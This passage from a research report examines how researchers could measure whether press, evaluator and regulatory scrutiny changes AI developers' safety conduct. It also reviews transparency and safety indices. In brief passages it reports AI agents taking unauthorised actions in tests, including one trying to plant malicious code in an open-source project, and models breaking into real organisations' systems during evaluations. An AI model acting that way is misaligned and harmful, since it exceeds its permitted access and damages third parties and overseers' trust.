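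A complete list of inquiries, like the one the SEC eventually released, includes those that were kept secret, but the regulator may still have chosen companies it already suspected. To study AI developers, researchers would need the dates of private letters and requests for information as well as announced investigations, and they would still have to explain why the regulator chose those companies.

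### Why these studies could measure an effect

These studies had hundreds or thousands of sites. The federal lottery covered 13,251 workplaces, and its 3% effect still had a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. With twelve workplaces, the standard error would have been about 33 times as large, or 55 points, so even an inspection that prevented every injury would not have produced a statistically significant result. The threshold design needs even more sites, because only those near the cutoff are informative. An AI law that applied only to developers above a certain revenue would be of little use for such a study unless several developers had revenues near the cutoff.

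Three of the studies also had measurements that did not depend on the watchers' reports. Duflo and colleagues could check auditors' reports against pollution samples, and Zou could check ground monitors' readings against satellite data. Levine and colleagues had compensation claims, which are not a physical measurement but are less sensitive to inspections than injury logs. Johnson had only what inspectors found, and had to deal with the resulting bias. Researchers have no comparable independent measure of how much care an AI developer takes before a release.

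Legal penalties gave companies and local governments a reason to respond. The largest changes were at Gujarat's dirtiest plants and in American counties close to the pollution limit, where penalties were most likely. Evaluators of AI models cannot impose penalties. If a regulator does not act on their reports, a developer may respond less than the Gujarat plants did, even if it did not choose its evaluator.

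## Finding usable changes in the scrutiny of AI companies

Researchers who study workplaces can get a list of inspections from the government. Nobody keeps such a list for AI developers, so a researcher would have to build one from news articles, evaluators' reports and the dates of official inquiries before looking for events that may have changed coverage. The researcher could then check each event against the three conditions: the event changed scrutiny, the companies' conduct did not cause the event, and the event affected conduct only through scrutiny. Regulators, evaluators and developers changed the scrutiny of AI companies many times in 2025 and 2026, but most of these changes clearly fail at least one condition. Events that have little to do with AI, such as newspaper layoffs and government shutdowns, are better candidates.

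### Counting articles and reporters

The simplest measure of press scrutiny is the number of articles about each developer, but many articles repeat the same discovery. On 30 September 2026, at least four articles reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies. They were a New York Post article, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and two articles from the news site Semafor, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) and *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

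It is better to count original reports and total articles separately, because the first indicates how likely journalists are to expose a fault and the second indicates how far the news would spread. In the earlier model of safety effort, these correspond roughly to the chance of exposure and the loss it causes.

Both counts rise when a company misbehaves, so a change in either is not enough by itself to show that scrutiny changed for an unrelated reason. The number of reporters covering AI developers depends less on any one company's conduct. A researcher could list everyone who wrote, say, five or more original stories about AI developers in a year, and record when each reporter's byline disappears from an outlet.

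The researcher should then check whether the scrutiny reappears elsewhere. Ashley Gold was a tech policy reporter at Axios in September 2025, when she commented on an earlier FTC inquiry in Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC*. A year later she co-wrote one of the Semafor articles. Meanwhile, another Axios reporter broke news about the same investigation. Anyone who counted only Axios bylines would have recorded a loss of scrutiny that OpenAI probably never noticed. Stock analysts who change brokerages cause the same problem.

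Most large outlets cover the same few developers, so a layoff at one of them rarely divides companies into clear treated and comparison groups. A researcher can instead measure what share of each company's coverage came from the outlet. Suppose a newspaper wrote 12 of last year's 40 original stories about one developer and 2 of the 40 about another. If it lays off half its AI reporters, the first developer can expect to lose 15% of its original coverage and the second 2.5%. The researcher then checks whether the first developer's conduct changed more. The shares have to come from before the layoffs, because later shares would partly reflect how the companies behaved.

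### Counting tests and inquiries

System cards often name the outside evaluators that tested a model. But the developer writes the card and may leave out a test or describe it vaguely, so a researcher should compare the card with the evaluators' own publications.

Those can be incomplete too. Between January and early November 2026, METR's page of updates listed six tests or reviews of Anthropic's work, two of OpenAI's and none of any other developer's. But Google and Meta had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot assessment that the page does not list. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participants gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Someone who relied on the page alone would wrongly conclude that METR had not examined Google or Meta.

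Publication dates can also be a poor guide to when scrutiny began. On 8 May, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but it must have started the work earlier. For each test, a researcher would want to know when it began and ended, how much access the evaluator had, whether the model was already on sale, and who chose the evaluator. Without these details, the researcher would count a three-week attack on a company's internal monitoring the same as a few days of sending prompts to a model.

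Many outsiders test models without an invitation. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) collected evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental costs and other social impacts. They found 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse, and outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly.

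Reuel and colleagues recorded each model's developer, year and openness, so their dataset is a good starting point for measuring evaluator coverage, but it would need additions. They left out joint evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, the evaluators that matter most for research on severe risks, because those evaluations mostly concern other dangers, such as biological weapons. Among academic papers, they kept only peer-reviewed ones, which may appear long after the tests, and their search ended in October 2025.

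For official inquiries, a researcher needs to know when the regulator opened the inquiry, when the company learned of it, when the public did, and when the regulator first demanded information. These dates can be months apart. The list should also record each inquiry's subject. In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about AI investments and partnerships. That inquiry was about competition, so it gave Anthropic little reason to test its models more carefully.

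### The candidates

The first six rows of the table describe kinds of events, and a researcher would have to find dated cases of each. The other rows list specific events that have happened or are due to happen.

| Change | Did scrutiny change? | Did the companies cause it? | Could it affect conduct in other ways? | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom layoffs | If AI reporters go and rivals do not replace them | Usually not | A general slump might | Promising, but a small change |
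| Reporter leaves the AI beat | Often not, if a rival hires the reporter | Not unless a developer hires the reporter | Unlikely | Promising, but a very small change |
| Donor funds a reporting post | If the outlet would not have hired anyway | Perhaps, if the donor is worried about certain companies | Donor may fund other watchdogs too | If chance or a tight budget decided which outlets got money |
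| Crowded news week | For a few days | Not if the event was unpredictable | Unlikely | Only for responses to particular stories |
| Shutdown or budget cut at a public institute | If tests stopped | Not for a general shutdown | Other agencies may stop work too | Shutdowns are promising but short |
| Tracker of company practices stops updating | Slightly | Usually not | Unlikely | Weak |
| FTC orders on chatbots, September 2025 | Yes | Partly | Lawsuits and a California bill | No |
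| FTC safety inquiry, 2026 | Yes, but the date is unclear | Partly | Several other changes within weeks | No |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | FTC demands on the same day | No |
| UK institute not given Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Yes, though US testers had access | Yes, as far as anyone knows | US policy may have changed too | No |
| METR investigates Anthropic's incidents, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Anthropic's own repairs | No |
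| METR staff work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Yes, from a high level | Yes | A wider safety push | No |
| California's SB 53, January 2026 | Somewhat | Not individually | New legal duties | Weak |
| New York's RAISE Act, January 2027 | Not yet | Not individually | New legal duties | Weak |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Not yet | Not individually | Other duties from 2027 | Only if audit dates vary by chance |
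| White House accord's auditor deadline, 31 December 2026 | Partly | Companies volunteered | New internal safety teams | No |

### Accidents at newspapers and public institutes

Layoffs at a newspaper usually have more to do with its finances than with any AI developer's safety practices. AI companies may contribute to the financial trouble, for example if people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting the newspaper's site, but a developer's effect on web traffic has no obvious connection with how carefully it tests its models. A bigger worry is that the layoffs may not reduce scrutiny of AI companies. AI is a popular subject, so editors may keep their AI reporters and cut other desks.

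A donor who pays for an AI reporter increases scrutiny, but donors choose causes that worry them. If a donor funds a post because one company has behaved badly, then the company's behavior led to the scrutiny, which is also the problem with comparing watched and unwatched companies. It would be better to study a donor who had suitable applications from ten news outlets, could afford to fund five, and picked them by lottery. The researcher could then compare developers that got much of their coverage from the winning outlets with those that got it from the others.

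Political disputes unrelated to AI can cause public evaluators to lose time. The US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 after Congress failed to agree on funding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the UK institute, is part of the Commerce Department, so the shutdown might have interrupted its work. A researcher would first need to find out which tests stopped, if any, and which developers had models waiting.

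Even if tests did stop, few developers release a major model in any six-week period. Private evaluators were still active. METR published a review of OpenAI's work on 23 October and one of Anthropic's on 28 October. A shutdown also disrupts other agencies, including the FTC, which had sent its chatbot orders less than three weeks earlier. The study would therefore estimate the effect of a general lapse in federal scrutiny, not the effect of losing one evaluator.

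Budget cuts aimed at a single institute are harder to use. A government that cuts its AI evaluator's budget may also want developers to release models faster, and developers may respond to that wish even if they never cared about the tests.

More money for an evaluator does not guarantee more scrutiny either. In August 2026, METR reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. It can spend this on evaluating companies that give it access, but money alone cannot get it access to the others. A security breach at an evaluator might be a better candidate, because a developer could suspend the evaluator's access for reasons unrelated to the developer's own safety record. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, but it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, and its reviews continued.

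Trackers of companies' safety practices may stop updating because a volunteer leaves or a grant ends, which usually has nothing to do with the companies. But few developers are likely to fear a tracker as much as a newspaper or a regulator. The tracker may also have been the researcher's source of data on conduct, in which case the data stops when the scrutiny does.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

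On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the seven orders reached six independent companies. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, though Datamation's *7 AI Giants Face US Government Crackdown over Kids' Safety* notes that the FTC can use what it learns in later investigations.

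These orders are attractive for a natural experiment because they have a clear date, named recipients and a specific subject, and because Anthropic did not receive one. But the FTC did not pick companies at random. Axios reported that parents were already suing OpenAI, Google and Character.AI over their children's suicides. OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI had announced parental controls or other protections for teenagers before the orders arrived. OpenAI had also been under a separate FTC investigation for two years, so the orders were a smaller change for it than for a company new to federal scrutiny.

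That leaves Snap and xAI, which Axios did not mention among the companies facing those lawsuits or announcing new protections. Two companies are too few for a convincing estimate, and the Grok scandal brought xAI much more scrutiny within months. California's State Assembly had also passed SB 243 two days before the orders, according to Lennett, of the news site Tech Policy Press. The bill required chatbot operators to adopt safeguards and allowed families to sue the operators.

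The FTC's 2026 inquiry has a less certain date. The agency told CBS News that it had opened the inquiry in the summer. Officials also said it began before OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, according to *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026). The inquiry became public on 30 September. On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). At least twelve weeks passed between the opening of the inquiry and these demands, and it is unclear when the companies first knew about the inquiry.

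If the officials are right, the Hugging Face break-in did not cause the inquiry. That would make the inquiry's opening a better candidate for a natural experiment than its later stages, because by October both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models and the FTC was asking about security incidents. But the FTC has not explained why it opened the inquiry, and earlier conduct may have been the reason.

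The inquiry may also have affected scrutiny by outside evaluators. The FTC is investigating METR too, according to Capelouto and Gold, and Brinsa reports that the agency plans to ask METR for information. A developer that expects an evaluator's files to reach a regulator may share less with the evaluator. Some later changes may therefore be due to this effect on evaluators rather than to the FTC's own scrutiny.

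State attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users about its chatbot's safety. The allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the lawsuits fail the second condition. They were not a sudden change either. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) shows that a coalition of states was already requesting information from the company by 12 June, four months earlier.

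### When Anthropic chose its own scrutiny

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the UK AI Security Institute test the model first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, though comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. The British government said only that the institute still worked closely with companies, including Anthropic.

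This looks like a sudden loss of scrutiny, but its usefulness as a natural experiment depends on why it happened. UK officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies. In June, the US government had temporarily restricted foreign access to two earlier Anthropic models. If it had also ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from foreign testers, the loss of scrutiny might have had little to do with the company's conduct.

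Some evidence goes against this explanation. The UK institute had tested the earlier Mythos 5 despite restrictions on that model, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, also notes that the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in tests a few weeks earlier, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid more such findings, or the timing may be a coincidence, and a researcher cannot use the event without knowing which.

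Anthropic has also invited more scrutiny. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, said that Anthropic was discussing an outside review with METR. In September, Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and employees for eight weeks.

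The extra scrutiny followed the incidents, so it fails the condition on conduct. It also changed how many incidents Anthropic knew about. While assembling transcripts for METR, the company found some that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. A simple count of incidents would rise from three to four as METR arrived, although the fourth had happened months earlier.

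The end of the agreement would not be a clean shock either, because METR might stay longer if it found something worrying. The two sides can extend the eight weeks by mutual agreement, and Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as it needed.

The most recent arrangement began in October. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

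The access is probably deeper than any METR had before, but the public sees much less of what METR learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than Сизов describes. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. Researchers should therefore record what evaluators can see separately from what they can publish, because the threat of publicity depends on what they can publish.

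SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point matters even if METR does excellent work, because a company that can end outside scrutiny of itself will probably allow it only while the benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

The arrangement cannot serve as a natural experiment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedded evaluators in a September essay, which SE Gyges quotes, and described the step as "part of a broader push" on safety and alignment. If Anthropic's models become safer in 2027, the cause might be METR's presence or the rest of the push.

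### Six changes in seventeen days

The arrival of METR's team was one of several changes that autumn. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that included working with outside auditors or evaluators.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Developers directly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Companies sign the accord | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others |
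| 30 September | FTC confirms its inquiry | Anthropic, OpenAI and others |
| About 9 October | White House task force announces that companies must report and fix incidents immediately | Whole industry |
| 14 October | FTC demands documents | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 14 October | State attorneys general sue | OpenAI |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces METR's access | Anthropic |

A difference-in-differences study using monthly data could not separate these changes. Suppose that Google is the comparison company and that it was affected only by the accord and the reporting rule, as the other two also were. Relative to Google, OpenAI then adds seven days of safety testing per model, and Anthropic adds five. If *f* is the effect of the FTC's inquiry, *s* that of the state lawsuits and *m* that of METR's access, then

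*f* + *s* = 7 and *f* + *m* = 5

These two equations have three unknowns. The inquiry might have added five days, the lawsuits two and METR none, or the inquiry might have added none, the lawsuits seven and METR five. Better data on testing times would not help, because each company received its own combination of changes. Daily data would help only if companies responded within days, and a safety team takes longer than that to hire staff or redesign a test.

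The researcher could still estimate the combined effect of everything that happened to OpenAI that autumn. But a policymaker could not use that estimate to decide whether to spend money on lawsuits, federal inquiries or evaluators.

### State laws and the accord's deadline

New laws usually apply to many companies at once, so the timing of the change in scrutiny doesn't depend on any one developer's conduct. California's SB 53, for example, took effect in January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers.

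The first requirement may have changed little for the best-known developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had already published safety policies by February 2025, according to METR. The law probably increased scrutiny more through its rules on incidents and whistleblowers. Those rules also create a detection effect, because they bring more incidents to light.

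The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. For a developer that already complies with California's rules, the main changes are a shorter reporting deadline and possible fines from a second state, up to $1 million for a first violation.

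A revenue threshold resembles the $40,000 cutoff for OSHA's press releases, but the OSHA study had many cases just above and just below the cutoff to compare. Alphabet's revenue is hundreds of times New York's threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic are also far above it. Comparing them with a start-up with $50 million in revenue would mostly show how large companies differ from small ones.

Suppose a researcher did find one developer with revenue of $550 million and another with $450 million. If the law had no effect, there would be an even chance that the company above the line tested its models for longer. With three companies on each side, the chance that all three above the line would test for longer than all three below it is 1 in 20. A study would therefore need at least six companies near the line, all fitting the pattern, to reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

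Successful AI companies also do not stay near the line for long. A developer whose revenue triples every year goes from $400 million to $600 million in about four and a half months. Meanwhile, it will probably hire staff, gain users and attract investors, all of which could change its safety practices. California's law uses the same $500 million figure, so a company that crosses the line comes under both states' rules for large developers.

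Illinois offers a larger change in scrutiny. A law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The delay gives companies about a year and a half to prepare. Suppose a developer raises its testing time from 20 days to 26 in the middle of 2027 to do well in its first audit. Its testing time would average 23 days in 2027 and 26 in 2028, so comparing the two years would show an increase of three days, half the true effect.

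The researcher could instead use the year before the law was signed as the starting point. That avoids counting the early preparation as normal behaviour, but the accord, the FTC's demands and the start of the RAISE Act then fall between the two measurements, which makes the law's effect harder to separate from theirs.

The accord's auditor deadline has both problems. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026. A later improvement could come from either. The RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027, and the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

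Companies can also act before the deadline. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access in October, so for Anthropic the change came at least eleven weeks before the deadline. Others may wait until late December, and companies that hire an auditor early probably differ from those that wait.

Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six companies Reuters named. If the new state laws also cover them, comparing them with the six might help separate the accord's effects from those of the laws. But there would be only two comparison companies, and the six agreed to the deadline voluntarily.

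## Measuring safety practice apart from what gets noticed

Because of the detection effect, a study of whether scrutiny makes AI developers safer needs a measure of conduct that does not change just because more or fewer people are looking. Several groups already score developers on safety or transparency, but most of their scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and changes in method make the scores hard to compare across years.

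### How records can rise while conduct improves

A simple identity connects the conduct effect with the detection effect:

recorded problems = true problems × share detected

Suppose a developer's models have 100 faults and outsiders detect 20% of them. Scrutiny then increases. The developer takes more care, which cuts the number of faults to 80, but outsiders now detect 40%.

| | True faults | Share detected | Recorded faults |
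|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| If only conduct changed | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| If only detection changed | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Both change | 80 | 40% | 32 |

Recorded faults rise by 60% even though true faults fall by 20%. An increase in the share detected from 20% to 25% would have been enough to hide this progress, because recorded faults would have stayed at 20. Any larger increase makes the developer look worse. A loss of scrutiny has the opposite effect. If the first and last rows were swapped, recorded faults would fall by 38% while true faults rose by 25%.

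Difference-in-differences cancels changes in detection that affect all companies equally, such as a new testing tool that everyone uses. But a coverage shock changes detection mainly at the treated companies, so this error remains. If the comparison companies stay at 20 recorded faults, the estimated effect of scrutiny is 12 additional faults, which has the wrong sign even if parallel trends hold.

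Researchers can sometimes estimate what share of faults is detected. Suppose two teams search the same model without sharing notes. The first finds 20 faults, the second finds 30, and six are on both lists. The first team found six of the second team's 30, or 20%, so its 20 faults suggest a total of about 100. This estimate will be too low if some faults are easy for everyone to find, because the lists then overlap more than they would by chance.

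### Robotaxis that had stopped driving

The number of actual problems also depends on how much people use a product. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the rate of harmful events per unit of use, the amount of use, and the chance that someone reports an event. They tested this on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days and to report their total mileage every year.

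In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's official collision reports fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is crowdsourced and relies on media reports, were 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a spike in media coverage.

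A company's collisions can therefore almost disappear without a visible fall in a record based on news reports. The rise in the database figure is far from statistically significant, and the figure covers all companies, so it does not show that recorded incidents at Cruise went up. Over several years, the correlation between monthly incidents in the database and monthly collision reports was only 0.12.

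The official reports do not show that Cruise had become more careful either, since its cars were no longer on the road. A measure of care would have to divide collisions by miles driven. Abraham and colleagues did this for the database incidents from late 2020 to late 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat, while incidents per mile seemed to decline, though that could be due to chance. For a chatbot or an AI agent, the equivalent of miles might be conversations or hours of work, and developers publish little about either.

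### Companies that got better at finding flaws

Better tools can also increase detection. In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software security flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 companies that had access with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing companies disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 more per company each month.

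All three methods find an increase, but its size varies. The 120% estimate comes from a log(1 + *y*) regression, which can mislead when many counts are zero, and the average Chinese firm disclosed less than one flaw a month. A Poisson regression gives an increase of about 210%. A comparison with large non-Chinese firms, over a shorter period, gives about 40%.

It is much more likely that these companies were finding more of the flaws they already had than that they had suddenly started to write much worse software, as treating disclosed flaws as a measure of poor security would imply. The number of flaws found by the companies' own teams rose from about four per company each month to 32. Companies also published flaws sooner after registering them, which suggests that they were not just clearing a backlog. Mosk could observe only the flaws that companies disclosed, so the study cannot show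 how many remain.

Counting only serious problems, on the assumption that they would come to light anyway, would not have worked here, because disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, by about 150%.

Percentages can also mislead. Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share then fell by about two-thirds, but the number of exploited flaws did not change. More than doubling the number of disclosed flaws would by itself cut the share by more than half, so most of the fall may reflect little change in attackers' behaviour.

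Detection also changed outside the treated group. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, now had to compete with the companies' own AI-assisted teams. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. If AI evaluators or journalists shift their attention in the same way, a shock at one developer will change the number of problems recorded at its rivals.

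One of Mosk's measures is less sensitive to detection. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software companies, records the date when it reports a flaw and publishes the details once the company has fixed it. The time between the report and publication measures how quickly a company deals with a flaw that someone else found, regardless of how many other flaws come to light. The Glasswing companies did not slow down, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The data cover only flaws that companies fixed, so the slowest repairs may be missing.

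### The Transparency Index: 37, 58, 40

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to track AI developers over time. The index measures whether a company discloses information about its general-purpose models, such as the data and computing power that went into them, their risks and how people use them. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies.

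| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched public sources | Original 100 |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Same 100 |
| 2025 | 40.7 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports, researchers searched for the other six | New set of 100 |

The averages suggest that transparency improved sharply and then collapsed, but the method also changed each time.

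In 2024, developers could earn points for previously unpublished information if they let the researchers publish it. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) reports that each developer disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this information was not detailed enough to earn a point, but the rest raised the average score by 14.2 points, about two-thirds of the total increase. Without it, the average would have been about 44.

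The new disclosures added to what the public knows. For example, AI21 Labs and Writer revealed the carbon emissions from building their models. But revealing the emissions did not change them, so a higher score does not mean that a company changed anything except what it published. The other seven points of the increase could come from earlier disclosures, from public information that the first search had missed, or from the change in which companies were scored.

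It is also unclear how much the first edition's low scores contributed to the improvement. In 2024, the eight developers that had been scored in 2023 averaged only one point more than the six newcomers. The gap should have been much larger if low scores had shamed developers into disclosing more. A direct request for information probably mattered more than an earlier bad score. However, the newcomers could also have read the first edition, and four of the six had released their models' weights openly, a practice associated with higher scores.

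*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had new indicators and several new companies. It contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Several newcomers did badly, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. The six companies that appear in all three editions give a fairer comparison. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, AI21 Labs 9, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Their average loss was about 11 points, compared with 17 for the headline figure.

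Even for these six companies, no two editions used both the same indicators and the same method. From 2023 to 2024, the indicators stayed the same, but the researchers switched from searching for information to asking the companies for it. Five of the six submitted reports in both 2024 and 2025, but the indicators changed between those editions. For the sixth, Anthropic, the researchers relied on a search in 2023, the company's own report in 2024, and a search again in 2025.

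Individual disclosures are easier to compare. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, which is a clear step back regardless of how the researchers collected the data. The indicators on computing also stayed largely the same, so a researcher could build a small consistent series from them, though it would measure only disclosure.

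### The Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more broadly. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives outside experts a file of evidence on each company. The experts assign letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance, and the company's overall score is the average of its six grades. The Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, used evidence up to 3 June.

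| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

This index changes less between editions than the Transparency Index. Eight of the nine companies were also in the Winter 2025 edition, 35 of the 37 indicators were the same, and only one new member joined the panel of seven experts. Of the eight returning companies, one received a higher grade, four received a lower grade and three received the same grade.

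Small changes in method could still explain some of these movements. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Both new indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, are in the current harms area. If they lowered OpenAI's grade in that area by one step, such as from C+ to C, its overall score would fall by 0.05, which is more than the amount by which it missed a C+. The experts also decide how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI's grade fell because of its conduct, the new indicators or the new expert.

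The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to be rounding. But xAI did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, after answering it for every earlier edition, and taking part in the survey is one of the indicators. A company that stops cooperating can therefore get a lower grade without becoming less careful. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it cannot check companies' claims independently.

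The index has another weakness as an outcome measure for studies of press coverage. An important part of its evidence came from investigative journalism that revealed practices companies had not disclosed. If a newspaper closed and its reporters stopped uncovering bad practices at a developer, the experts would see less damaging evidence, and the developer's grade might go up. A researcher could separately use the parts of the index that do not have this problem, such as the results of outside safety tests on the models.

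### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of which ones each of the 16 companies had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

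A low score may only mean that a company didn't disclose its practices. Wang and colleagues gave a point only if they found enough evidence in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. On protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have excellent security but not describe it because the details could help thieves. Others barely develop models of their own and have little to protect.

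Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own publications rather than news reports or leaks. One advantage is that a change in press coverage can affect the score only if the company publishes something different, whereas it can affect the Safety Index directly.

The larger problem is that Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so the 53% might be a big improvement on 2022 or no improvement at all. A researcher could apply the same 30 indicators to archived web pages from before the commitments, but some pages would be missing, which would make the earlier scores too low. The safest approach would be to score only documents that the archive captured at both dates.

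### Changes that companies do not announce

Safety frameworks are better suited to comparison over time, because companies publish new versions and often keep the old ones online. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every available version from twelve developers and compared each revision with the company's own account of it, such as a list of changes or a blog post. The silent revision rate is the share of important changes that the account does not identify.

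Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, from seven companies, one commitment at a time. A commitment could stay the same, become stronger or weaker, disappear, move to another document, or be new. A change counted as important if it affected at least one of six things:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold that triggers it
- who has to act
- how binding it is
- what the company will disclose
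- what happens as a result

The next step was to compare each important change with the company's account of it. The account could announce the change and its direction, mention only the general topic, or leave the change out. For example, one Google DeepMind threshold originally referred to AI doubling the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. The new version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". The announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels, which gave readers no sign that a number had been removed.

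Four of the twelve revisions were by xAI, which published no account of them, so they have no silent revision rate. The other eight contained 392 important changes:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced it, with its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned only the general topic | 134 | 34% |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30% |

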